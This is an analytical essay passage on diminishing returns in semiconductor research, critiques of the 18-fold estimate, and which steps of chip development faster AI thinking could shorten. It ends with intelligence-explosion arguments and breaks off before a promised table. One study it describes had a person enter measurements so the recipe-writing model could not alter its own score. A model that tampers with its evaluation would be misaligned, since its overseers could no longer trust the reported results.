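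The draft with the higher figure lists large companies whose early spending was still missing, among them AT&T, IBM, Toshiba, Hitachi, Philips and Siemens. Leaving them out made the industry's research spending in 1971 look much smaller than it was. Intel accounts for 2.7% of all semiconductor research in 1971 in that draft, compared with 0.4% in the September version. If Intel's own figure stayed the same, the estimated total for 1971 rose almost sevenfold between the two versions. The estimated growth in research effort shrank by less than that, from 78-fold to 18-fold, so the 2014 total must also have risen, by a factor of about 1.6.

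Early research still missing from the data could lower the estimate again, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions would be misleading. If the true effort in 1971 was 1.5 times what they recorded, and the 2014 figure is complete, effort rose 12-fold instead of 18-fold. But the later figures also have gaps, because the data come mainly from the accounts of listed companies. These leave out universities, government laboratories, the research centre imec and Zeiss, the maker of ASML's mirrors.

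The economists estimate the number of researchers at foreign companies by dividing the companies' research spending by American wages. Nintil, a blog that reworked the study's data, questions this choice for firms in Taiwan and Europe. If an engineer in Taiwan costs less than one in California, the same budget hires more people, and the industry's move to Asia would have raised the number of researchers by more than the estimate shows.

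### Steep and mild diminishing returns

Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the US economy as a whole, where it fell by about 5% a year. That seems to suggest that chips are an unusually hard technology to improve. But they also improved far more each year, and β takes this into account. It comes from the equation

research productivity = α × A^(−β)

where A is the level of the technology and α is a constant. If β is 0, progress never makes further progress harder. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time the technology doubles.

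The equation implies that research productivity falls each year by β times the growth rate of A. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while A grew by 35%, so β is 0.19, which the economists round to 0.2. For the economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, and β is 3.4.

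The last column of the table, 2^β, is the factor by which research effort must rise to keep up the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Effort after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.14× |
| US listed firms, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1× |
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11× |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 14–79× |
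| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 23–147× |

For each crop, the higher values count only research on seeds, and the lower values also count research on crop protection. When crop protection is included, cotton is the only crop whose research productivity rose, which gives it a negative β.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the fast decline in semiconductor research productivity to the fast growth of research effort. Better chips are useful in so many products that companies kept hiring more researchers. Those researchers doubled transistor counts every two years, which quickly used up the easier improvements. In the model, steady growth requires effort to grow at β times the growth rate of the technology. If effort had grown by 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, transistor counts would have grown by about 17% a year, and research productivity would have fallen half as fast.

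A low β partly reflects what the economists chose to measure. By Moore's figures, the dimensions of chip features halved about every six years for much of the period. Measuring progress by feature size would give a growth rate of 11.6% a year and a β of 0.6 for the same research and the same chips. Corn yields took about half a century to double, but doubling the harvest matters much more than doubling the transistors on a chip. So researchers got many more doublings for their effort in semiconductors than in farming, but not necessarily more value.

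*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) also estimates β for the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which depends on the disputed price indexes for chips. The estimate for 1975 to 2011 is 0.3, higher than 0.2 but still far below the figures for crops or the whole economy.

### What happens when researchers duplicate each other's work

β describes how a technology gets harder to improve as it advances. Research can also become less productive simply because more people are doing it at the same time, for example when two teams solve the same problem. Economists describe this with a second number, λ, by replacing research effort S in the growth equation with S^λ. With a λ of 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. With a λ of 0.75, they produce only 2^0.75, or 1.68, times as much.

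Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1. They argue that crowding matters most when an industry expands suddenly, and that adding people gradually over decades should cause less of it. They note that economists disagree on the value, and that one has considered values above 1 because researchers can help each other. When they repeat the calculation with a λ of 0.75, research productivity for Moore's law falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which would make β about 0.15.

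The historical record cannot separate the two effects, because steady growth determines only the ratio of β to λ, which is about 0.19. Spending and transistor counts would look the same for a technology that gets harder quickly without crowding as for one that gets harder slowly with a lot of crowding.

Duplication of research seems to have declined, since far fewer firms developed leading-edge processes in 2014 than in 2000. If there was less duplication in 2014 than in the 1970s, the effort behind each independent line of development rose more than 18-fold, and the work became harder than the headline estimate implies.

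Bloom and colleagues mention that research productivity might also fall because companies do defensive research to protect their market position. They do not estimate how common this is, but it would have to be very common to explain the fall. If half of the industry's research in 2014 had been defensive and none in 1971, useful effort would still have risen ninefold. The growing number of masks per chip and the decades spent on EUV lithography also suggest that the problems have become harder.

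The other reason is a decline in publicly funded basic research. For example, Intel's consortium replaced government funding for EUV work at the US national laboratories. Company research budgets then rose, but the total effort may have hardly changed. The consortium's funding was small, however, compared with the industry's later spending on EUV.

Chipmakers also benefit from progress in other fields, such as materials science, that does not appear in their research budgets. This help raises measured research productivity. It could have caused the decline in productivity only if it was more important in the 1970s than later, and the economists know of no evidence that it was.

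### Less able researchers

Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less able, and the difficulty of research has risen less than it seems. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of workers employed in research tripled over that time. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, those who joined later would be less able on average.

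Ekerdt and Wu cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. Using a government survey that follows the same college graduates over several years, they find that people who left research had earned less than those who stayed. This suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were below average in ability. They combine this finding with the widening spread of earnings since 1960 in a model of how people choose their education and work. In their model, the expansion of college education is the main cause of the decline in researchers' average ability, while graduates' choices between research and other work raised it slightly.

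This type of decline ends when the share of workers in research stops rising. A broad class of models predicts a long-run economic growth rate 1.85 times as high when they account for this decline.

Bloom and colleagues' use of wages partly solves this problem, because less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to measured effort. But they divide research spending by the income of the average male graduate. If the average graduate has also become less able, that income has risen too slowly and the estimate of effort is too high. In the online appendix, they test this by adding 1% a year to wage growth. The yearly fall in research productivity then shrinks from 6.8% to 5.8%, or a 12-fold decline overall. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives 5.6%, or about 11-fold.

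Ekerdt and Wu's estimate gives almost the same result. A 49% decline over 57 years is 1.2% a year, or about 40% over the 43 years in the chip data. Multiplying 18 by 0.6 gives 11.

It is unclear how much of this applies to semiconductors. Ekerdt and Wu studied American scientists and engineers in every field, while chipmakers and toolmakers recruit worldwide and can be selective when they pay well. But even if the full decline applied to their researchers and the narrow measure were correct, research effort would still have risen about fivefold, with each doubling taking about 8% more research than the last.

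### Transistor counts as a measure of progress

DeLong objected to the study's starting point. He found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal and to say that research has become harder whenever it takes more people to sustain that growth. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would raise it from 32 million to 64 million times its original level. He was not surprised that this would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling.

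In absolute terms, researchers have become vastly more productive. A doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. It took 18 times the research effort, so each researcher-year added about 165,000 times as many. Bloom and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would in some ways be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

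Percentages are still the better measure for most purposes. A company deciding whether to develop a new process wants to know how much cheaper or more capable its chips will be than the current ones, and a million extra transistors add little to a chip that already has billions. DeLong's objection is more useful as a warning about the word "harder". Nintil similarly asks why problems should become more difficult faster than researchers' tools improve, since chip designers, for example, use computers that their predecessors' chips made possible. The 18-fold figure includes the effect of those better tools, so it measures how much more the difficulty has grown than the tools have improved.

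Transistor counts rose partly because chips got larger. Density doubled only about every three years until around 2000, and about every two years for some time afterwards. If the faster pace lasted until 2014, density was growing 1.5 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. In that case, research productivity fell 12-fold instead of 18-fold, but over about 17 doublings instead of 21.5, so β is still about 0.2 and each doubling took about 16% more research than the one before.

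The estimate also includes research that wasn't aimed at making transistors smaller. Broadcom and Qualcomm design chips but leave the manufacturing to others, and since the mid-2000s the whole industry has put much of its effort into saving power. Nintil doubts that firms like Broadcom belong in the sample and tries to isolate the companies that make transistors smaller. Counting only TSMC and the toolmakers, Nintil finds that spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. Dividing that spending by wages gives an 8.1-fold rise in research effort.

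Nintil takes TSMC's 8.1-fold rise in research effort over 20 years as agreeing with the narrow estimate of 8, but that estimate covers 43 years. At its rate, effort would have risen only 2.6-fold in 20 years. TSMC's rise works out to 10.5% a year. With transistor counts doubling every two years, that means 23% more research for each doubling and a β of 0.3. On this evidence, removing chip designers from the sample makes the diminishing returns look steeper. But the result has the same weakness as the Intel figure, because TSMC was a young company in 1995 and over the next 20 years took over work that other chipmakers had done for themselves.

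Nintil also considers whether Intel had become worse at research. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, before adjusting for wages, and AMD's rose 2.4-fold. But between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a common performance test, while Intel's improved only 1.5-fold. AMD started from a much weaker position and could use TSMC's manufacturing research without counting it in its own spending. Intel's trouble with its 10 nm process must have wasted some effort, but most of that came after 2014, and research productivity had been falling for decades while Intel led the industry.

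### Rising patents per research dollar

The broadest recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), whose title, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, states their conclusion. They argue that dividing growth by research effort combines two steps, turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. A decline in the ratio does not show which step has become less effective.

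To separate them, the economists linked patents to census records of almost all US businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, were about 1.5 times as high at the end of the period as at the start. Patent quality does not seem to have fallen, since the numbers of frequently cited patents and unusually novel ones also rose relative to spending. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s.

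Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken either. Instead, the growth not accounted for by firms' own patents fell after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

Fort and colleagues' results seriously challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy. The results are much less relevant to semiconductors, which the researchers did not estimate separately. Manufacturers' share of US patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, while the share from companies in information and professional services grew, so the overall rise could come largely from outside the chip industry. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly listed firms, which make up most of the chip data. Fort and colleagues also write that their findings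 are consistent with a slowdown within a maturing technology. They saw a burst of novel patents during the computer and internet boom of the 1980s and 1990s, followed by a decline.

Chip research also has less need for patents as a measure of progress, because researchers can count transistors directly. Suppose chipmakers' patents per unit of research effort rose 1.5-fold while their research productivity fell 18-fold. The average patent would then have contributed only a 27th as much to the growth of transistor counts as before. Estimating how much faster chips would improve with more research requires relating research spending to growth in transistor counts, as Bloom and colleagues did.

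Fort and colleagues' criticism of β does apply to chips. They point out that economists who use this model can always make it match the data by choosing a different β for each sector and period. The 0.2 for semiconductors therefore summarizes what happened between 1971 and 2014, and it could change if the technology enters a different phase.

### Effort and growth since 2014

A steady 35% has become harder to assume since the data ended. If growth slows while research effort stays the same, research productivity falls in proportion. At 20% growth a year, the 18-fold decline becomes 18 × 35/20, or about 31-fold. The table repeats this calculation for several measures from earlier in the record, holding effort at its 2014 level. For density, it uses the slower starting rate of one doubling every three years.

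| Measure | Doubling time around 1971 | Recent doubling time | Research per doubling compared with 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, if Moore's law still holds | 2 years | 2 years | 18× |
| Transistors per chip, at 20% growth a year | 2 years | 3.5 years | 31× |
| Transistors per die, Nvidia's largest GPUs, 2020–2024 | 2 years | 4 years | 36× |
| Logic density, TSMC, 2020–2028 | 3 years | 6.5 years | 39× |
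| Density of a whole chip, TSMC, 2020–2028 | 3 years | 9.5 years | 57× |

The first row is still defensible for record-holding products, but only if several joined dies count as one chip.

Research effort has also changed. Intel's yearly research spending rose from about $11.5 billion in 2014 to $16.5 billion in 2024, TSMC's from about $1.9 billion to $6.4 billion, and ASML's from about €1.1 billion to €4.3 billion. If skilled wages rose by around 40% over the decade, Intel's effort hardly changed, TSMC's rose about 2.4-fold and ASML's almost threefold. The three companies' combined effort rose by about a third, or 3% a year, less than half the industry's earlier rate. If the whole industry followed the same trend, the 31-fold figure becomes about 41-fold. If TSMC and ASML are the better guide, because Intel was losing its lead, it becomes nearly 80-fold.

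These figures also allow a rough test of β. Starting from 35% growth in 2014, with research effort rising by 3% a year and a β of 0.19, the model predicts that growth would have slowed to about 26% a year by 2024, a rate at which transistor counts double every 2.7 years. Counts on Nvidia's largest dies took about four years to double, and TSMC's density is growing more slowly still. Assuming faster growth in research effort would widen the gap between the model and the actual figures. The evidence is limited to three companies and one series of GPUs, and some of the newer research went into packaging and stacking, which do not raise the count per die. Still, diminishing returns in fitting more transistors onto a single die now look steeper than they were between 1971 and 2014.

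## Which steps of chip development more thinking could shorten

Developing a node takes years, and engineers spend much of that time waiting for test wafers, machines and buildings. More or better thinking shortens a stage only if the delay comes from a problem engineers haven't yet worked out. Algorithms can now find good settings for some individual process steps with fewer experiments, and TSMC calculates masks on faster computers. Neither has visibly shortened the development of a whole node, and the time between TSMC's nodes has grown from two years to three.

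### From a new transistor to a full plant

Development starts with device research, which means making a few transistors of a new kind to see how well they work. In process integration, engineers then combine the hundreds of steps that make a complete chip and adjust them so that no step damages what earlier ones have built. In yield learning, they send test wafers through a plant, find out why chips fail, change the process and try again. Meanwhile the company builds a plant and orders machines, and its customers design chips. TSMC says it now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

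TSMC's recent nodes give a rough timetable for developing a process. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists yield learning and setting up a baseline process among that year's work on A14, which is due in volume production in 2028. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC planned to start risk production of N2 (a trial run before the process is fully proven) at the end of 2024, about a year before volume production. On TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call, chairman C.C. Wei said that a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts".

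The entries for test wafers and masks are estimates, worked out below.

| Stage | Time | Waits mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Device research | 8 years from IBM's 2017 nanosheet chip to N2, including later stages | Experiments |
| Process integration and yield learning | At least 4 years for A14 | Experiments |
| One pass of test wafers | 3–5 months | Machines and queues |
| Calculating a set of masks | Weeks | Calculation |
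| Risk production | About 1 year for N2 | Experiments |
| Introducing a new type of machine | About 2 years for High-NA at Intel, over 30 for EUV | Building and experiments |
| Plant construction | 2–3 years | Building |
| Increasing output | 1–2 years | Building and experiments |

These stages overlap, so shortening one may not get the node into production sooner. Suppose better simulation cut A14's four years of process development to two. A new plant would still take two to three years to build, so production would have to wait for construction unless TSMC started building before it knew which machines the process needed. Machines are also scarce, and Wei said TSMC was pressing its suppliers to deliver earlier. Converting older capacity avoids part of the wait, and TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

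Even a finished process takes time to install in a new plant. TSMC said in April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona plant was complete, but volume production there will not start until the second half of 2027. The plant will use a 3 nm process that TSMC has run in Taiwan since 2022.

### Waiting for test wafers

A plant takes 1 to 1.5 days on average to process each patterned layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. A chip with about 100 layers, Patel and Koch's count for Intel's 14A, would therefore take 100 to 150 days. At that rate, only seven to eleven complete passes fit one after another in three years. Engineers run many variations side by side and test some steps on wafers with only a few layers, but they still have to wait for a complete wafer when the next experiment depends on its result.

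Robert Leachman, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chips took much longer to make because their complexity had grown faster than the productivity of the tools.

Wafers spend most of their time in the plant waiting in front of machines, as EmbeddedRelated explains. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and processing times,

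total time = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80%, a wafer takes five times as long as the processing alone, and at 60% it takes 2.5 times as long. A company could therefore halve the total time by buying a third more machines. That would be very expensive for a whole plant, though less so for a small development line. Better scheduling is cheaper. Nvidia (2026) reports that TSMC calculates its schedules on GPUs and has seen "notable improvements" in productivity, but gives no figure.

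Slow passes also delay yield learning. A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish each one holds 200,000 unfinished wafers. If engineers discover a fault only in final testing, many of those wafers may already have it.

AnandTech reported in 2024 that TSMC had more than 80% of its N2 test memory chips working over a year before mass production. Those chips store 256 megabits, which takes up about 7 mm² at N2's density. With the same density of defects, about 3% of phone processors measuring 105 mm² would have worked. That estimate is probably too low, since memory is packed more tightly than most logic, but TSMC clearly had a lot to fix.

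Yield can improve quickly once a process is in production. LaPedus's *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* quotes an analyst's estimate that the yield of Intel's 18A rose from 65% to 85% in one quarter, compared with 90% for TSMC's N2. Under the Poisson formula, 18A's rise means that the average number of fatal defects per die fell from 0.43 to 0.16. In May, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had put the improvement at 7–8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). An 18A wafer has so many layers that it spends more than three months in the plant, so many of the gains probably came from changes Intel had made months earlier.

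### Engineers against algorithms in 2023

Even if passes are slow, engineers can save time and money by needing fewer of them. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether algorithms help. The team works at Lam Research, which makes etching machines. Engineers there typically try about a hundred of the many trillions of possible combinations of settings for a process, because each experiment costs more than $1,000.

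The researchers simulated one manufacturing step, in which a plasma etches a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. For each recipe, players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature, and received six measurements and a picture of the hole. They had to bring all six measurements within their target ranges as cheaply as possible. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. About one in 35,000 random recipes met the target.

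Three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience played, along with three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first and then struggled to get every measurement right at once.

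The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next recipe. Three versions each ran 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target for $739,000.

The researchers then gave the algorithms the expert's early results and told them to search only within ranges the expert considered sensible. With the smallest amount of expert data, the algorithms beat the expert in 20% to 43% of runs. The algorithms did best when they took over somewhat later, and the best version had a median total cost of $52,000. If the expert continued beyond that point, the total cost rose again, because each extra experiment cost money and helped the algorithm little.

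Experts did well at the start because they knew which parts of the enormous search space to ignore. Restricting a random recipe to the expert's ranges made it about 90 times as likely to meet the target. Random guessing within those ranges would have beaten the expert 13% of the time, compared with about 4% for the unaided algorithms. Close to the target, the settings interact, so the engineers' habit of changing only one or two at a time put them at a disadvantage to the algorithms, which changed many at once.

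The study simulated a single step, and the best moment for the handover depended on the engineer and the algorithm. Kanarik and colleagues also expected resistance from engineers in real laboratories, who would have to accept recipes that no one could explain and watch the algorithm make what looked like mistakes.

### Later experiments, some on real wafers

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching the same etching targets in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for the expert and algorithm together and 84 for the senior engineer. The comparison is unfair because the five iterations leave out the data used to train a neural network to imitate the etching machine. The team also worked entirely in simulation. Their recipe uses one power setting and two gas flows outside the ranges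 the senior engineer considered, so it may rely on errors in the simulation.

The partnership in the 2023 study seems to have saved more money than time. The engineer's 84 recipes cost $105,000, so they must have been run in 21 batches. The algorithm tried one recipe per batch, so the partnership's $52,000 could have paid for as many as 26 batches. If every batch takes equally long, the cheaper method may have been no faster.

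Automated tuning also saved little time in a test on real wafers. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used an algorithm to tune a laser that cuts wafers into dies. The algorithm chose 11 settings, a technician ran the machine, and quick optical inspection ruled out bad recipes before slower tests that break the dies. On production wafers, this took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers.

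| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Meets requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe for other products | 3.70 | No |
| Standard recipe, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Best recipe the algorithm tried | 2.81 | Yes |
| Recipe predicted from all the algorithm's data | 3.25 | Yes |
| Predicted recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

The fastest acceptable recipe came from an engineer improving the algorithm's result. In 2023, the best results had come from the reverse order, with the engineer working first and the algorithm second. The new recipe was 34% faster than the engineer's own, while the algorithm's prediction alone was 8% faster. Experts had also decided at the start how to weigh speed against strength. The clearest saving was in expert labour, since a technician could run the search.

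Language models could take over part of the expert's early role, because they have some knowledge of process engineering before the first experiment. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a model writing recipes for a real machine that deposits thin films. The study compared the resulting mirrors with one made from a human recipe, and a person entered every measurement so that the model could not alter its own score. The paper also reports sixteen ways the interface to the model failed, so connecting such a model to factory equipment takes considerable work.

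### Faster mask calculation

Mask design depends much more on calculation, because engineers have to distort the patterns so that they print correctly (optical proximity correction). eeNews Europe reported in 2024 that one set of masks could take 30 million hours of processor time. That is about a month on 40,000 processors.

Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this work to GPUs. In joint tests with TSMC in 2024, it ran 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for conventional ones, according to Design & Reuse. Nvidia now reports a much smaller gain from TSMC's use of the software, a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or turnaround time at the same cost of ownership. The gain is probably smaller because GPU systems cost far more than the machines they replace, which reduces the speedup per dollar. Both sets of figures come from Nvidia, which sells the software,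 though Wei endorsed it in each announcement.

If the calculation takes a month, a 20–50% cut saves 6 to 16 days. That is useful but small compared with the three to five months a pass through the plant takes. Some of the saving may not shorten the schedule, because the masks for the last layers can be finished while the first layers are in production. Faster calculation may matter more because it lets engineers use masks with curved shapes, which take more computing.

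People also spend time writing the instructions for the correction software, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. These are mostly rules for particular patterns, and a rule that fixes one fault can cause another. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a fairly small language model that could read process manuals, edit the rules, run a commercial simulator and keep notes on what it learned. They tested it on 20 small areas of a 45 nm design, with ten simulator runs for each.

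The language model cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nm for gate patterns and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm for wiring. Without the special tools and notes, it reached 17.3 and 19.6 nm. Bayesian optimisation barely helped, reaching 17.9 and 21.8 nm, because it could only tune existing settings, while the language model could also write new rules. Li and colleagues did not compare the model with human engineers or print any wafers. Still, more thinking should help most with this kind of work, since a trial needs only a computer.

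### Whether simulation can replace test wafers

*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (2026) reviews ways of combining machine learning with physical simulation to design transistors and processes. Simulated trials can be far cheaper than real ones. A trial in Kanarik and colleagues' simulator took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, which costs well under a dollar at typical cloud prices, while a real trial costs more than $1,000. Nvidia reports that its GPUs run TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times as fast.

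Faster simulation saves little time if the wafers take as long as before. When a study needs one month of calculation and four months for a wafer, making the calculation 50 times faster shortens the study from five months to just over four. To save more, engineers have to trust the simulation enough to skip the wafer.

Accuracy limits how often simulators can replace experiments. The etching simulator divided space into 25 nm cells, and its results varied by about 2 nm between runs. That variation is acceptable for a hole 200 nm wide but far too much for a nanosheet, where a single atomic layer matters. Kanarik and colleagues had adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the trends in real data, and they expect any model to need new measurements near its target. Leeftink and colleagues say that no accurate simulator exists for laser dicing.

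Rare failures are even harder to simulate. To be 95% confident that a layer with 100 billion contact holes has fewer than one failure on average, engineers need to see about 300 billion holes without a failure. Three perfect chips would be enough, and one wafer contains about 60 large chips. Simulating that many holes at ten minutes each would take a 16-core computer almost six million years. Statistical shortcuts can greatly reduce the number of simulations, but only if engineers know how the process varies, which they learn from wafers.

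Undocumented know-how is another reason for physical trials, though probably a weaker one. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest nodes because production has to work closely with research, which suggests that its engineers cannot simply write down the process and send it elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe the reasons behind past changes as scattered across engineers, code and logs. But software that runs experiments can record each change and its result. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026) reports a written rule extracted from an automated search for the best way to grow a gallium oxide film. A person who followed the rule without an algorithm came close to the best result in 58 runs.

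Simulation should therefore save the most time in early development, when engineers choose materials and narrow down recipes, and the least in yield learning. If it cut the number of complete passes from eight to four, at four months each, process development would be 16 months shorter. None of these studies tested this on a complete node. They tuned single steps or corrected small patterns, and a recipe that works well alone may damage structures made in another step.

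## What the record implies about returns to design intelligence

If ten times as much thinking went into chips, from more engineers or from AI systems, transistor density would almost certainly rise faster, but people disagree about how much faster. The equation that economists fit to the industry's history implies that density would rise tenfold in ten months. That is impossibly fast because a single pass of test wafers takes three to five months. Roughly allowing for such delays stretches the ten months to several years. Writers on AI have used the same history to argue for both very low and very high returns to extra thinking.

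### The argument for low returns

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet wrote in 2012 that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of computing was only a few times broader. Chollet thought physicists achieved no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, despite far greater resources. He explained this by arguing that making an impact in a given field gets exponentially harder over time.

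Chollet applied this to AI in a 2017 essay, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Science already improves itself, because researchers use their discoveries to build better tools, yet Chollet found that its progress was roughly linear. When one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and researchers need ever longer training in ever narrower fields. Chollet concluded that smarter machines would keep this process going without changing its pace much.

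Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) starts from the chip data. At a conference, many people had asked Michael Webb, one of the economists behind the 18-fold estimate, why the study compares a percentage growth rate with an absolute number of researchers. Webb answered that a discovery should shrink transistors by a percentage. A material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip previously had a hundred or a million. If discoveries stayed equally easy to make, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant growth rate.

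Alexander thinks nobody should have expected progress to speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. If economic growth had kept pace with their number since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. By the same reasoning, if the ten or so founders of experimental psychology made ten great discoveries, today's hundred thousand psychologists should be making a hundred thousand. He therefore treats steady progress from exponentially growing effort as normal, and thinks it happens because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

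These arguments are good evidence that β, the measure of how fast research gets harder, is above zero, but they don't help estimate its size. Corn and chips both show steady growth from exponentially growing research effort, yet β is 4.5 to 7.2 for corn and 0.2 for chips.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Moore's law can likewise look linear if we count process nodes instead of transistors.

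### The argument for high returns

The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) repeats a story in which Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later becoming a billion times as powerful, all at the historical pace. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same when computers that powerful could presumably do the engineers' work.

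Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down a curve relating investment in thinking to its return, so that historical data could rule some of the curves out. For chips, the equation from the 18-fold study serves this purpose:

growth = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the number of transistors on a chip (or their density), α is a constant, and λ allows for duplicated work.

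If λ is 1, the equation implies that A is proportional to all the research ever done, raised to the power 1/β. For chips, 1/β is 5, so doubling total research doubles A five times, a 32-fold gain. For the US economy, β is 3.4, so doubling total research raises productivity by only 23%. On this measure, research has had much higher returns in chips than in the economy as a whole.

Better chips could also supply some of the research effort. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, describes a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips run more AI. It treats this separately from two other loops, one in which AI improves its own software and one in which AI-controlled factories make more chips.

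Forethought describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do research as well as people and improve their own efficiency. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Chips easily meet this condition, since their β of 0.2 is far below even a λ of 0.75. But a better transistor adds no research effort until a plant has made chips with it, whereas new software can run on existing machines almost immediately.

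Some philosophers doubt that such models tell us much. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by David Thorstad discusses Nick Bostrom's argument that a large amount of design effort will make AI much more intelligent. Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe rapid improvement but are not evidence that it will happen. The chip record is the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, although it concerns transistors rather than intelligence.

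### How long a tenfold rise would take

With growth at 35% a year and effort rising by 7% a year to sustain it, density rises tenfold in ln(10)/0.35, or 6.6 years. If effort stays constant instead, growth fades as the work gets harder, and the time is

t = (10^β − 1) / (β × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. For a β of 0.2 and a g of 35%, that is 0.585/0.07, or 8.4 years. Ten times the effort divides the time by 10^λ, which leaves 0.8 years if λ is 1 and 1.5 years if it is 0.75.

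The 0.8 years seems less strange compared with the research already done. If effort has always grown by 7% a year, all past research adds up to 1/0.07, or about 14 years of work at the current level. Another 8.4 years of work at that level would raise the total by 58%, and 1.58 to the fifth power is about 10. If only the amount of research mattered, ten times as many researchers would do that work in about ten months.

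This calculation is not a forecast, and density no longer grows by 35% a year. Returns also appear to have diminished more steeply since 2014. If effort has risen by 3% a year, a β of about 0.4 reproduces the four-year doubling of transistors per die on Nvidia's largest GPUs. The table repeats the calculation with that β and the slower recent rates to show how many years a tenfold rise would take.

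| Starting growth rate | β | Effort rises to sustain growth | Effort constant | Ten times the effort | Ten times the effort, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 17% (transistors per die, Nvidia) | 0.4 | 13 | 22 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 11% (logic density, TSMC) | 0.4 | 22 | 35 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 7% (density of a whole chip, TSMC) | 0.4 | 32 | 52 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

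At today's rates, even ten times the effort would take roughly two to nine years to raise density tenfold. The β of 0.4 is a rough fit to a few companies and one series of GPUs, so the lower rows are less certain than the first.

The choice of λ is a bigger weakness, because the historical record determines only the ratio of β to λ. Each pair of values below reproduces the same history (35% growth with effort rising by 7% a year), but each implies a different effect from a sudden jump in effort.

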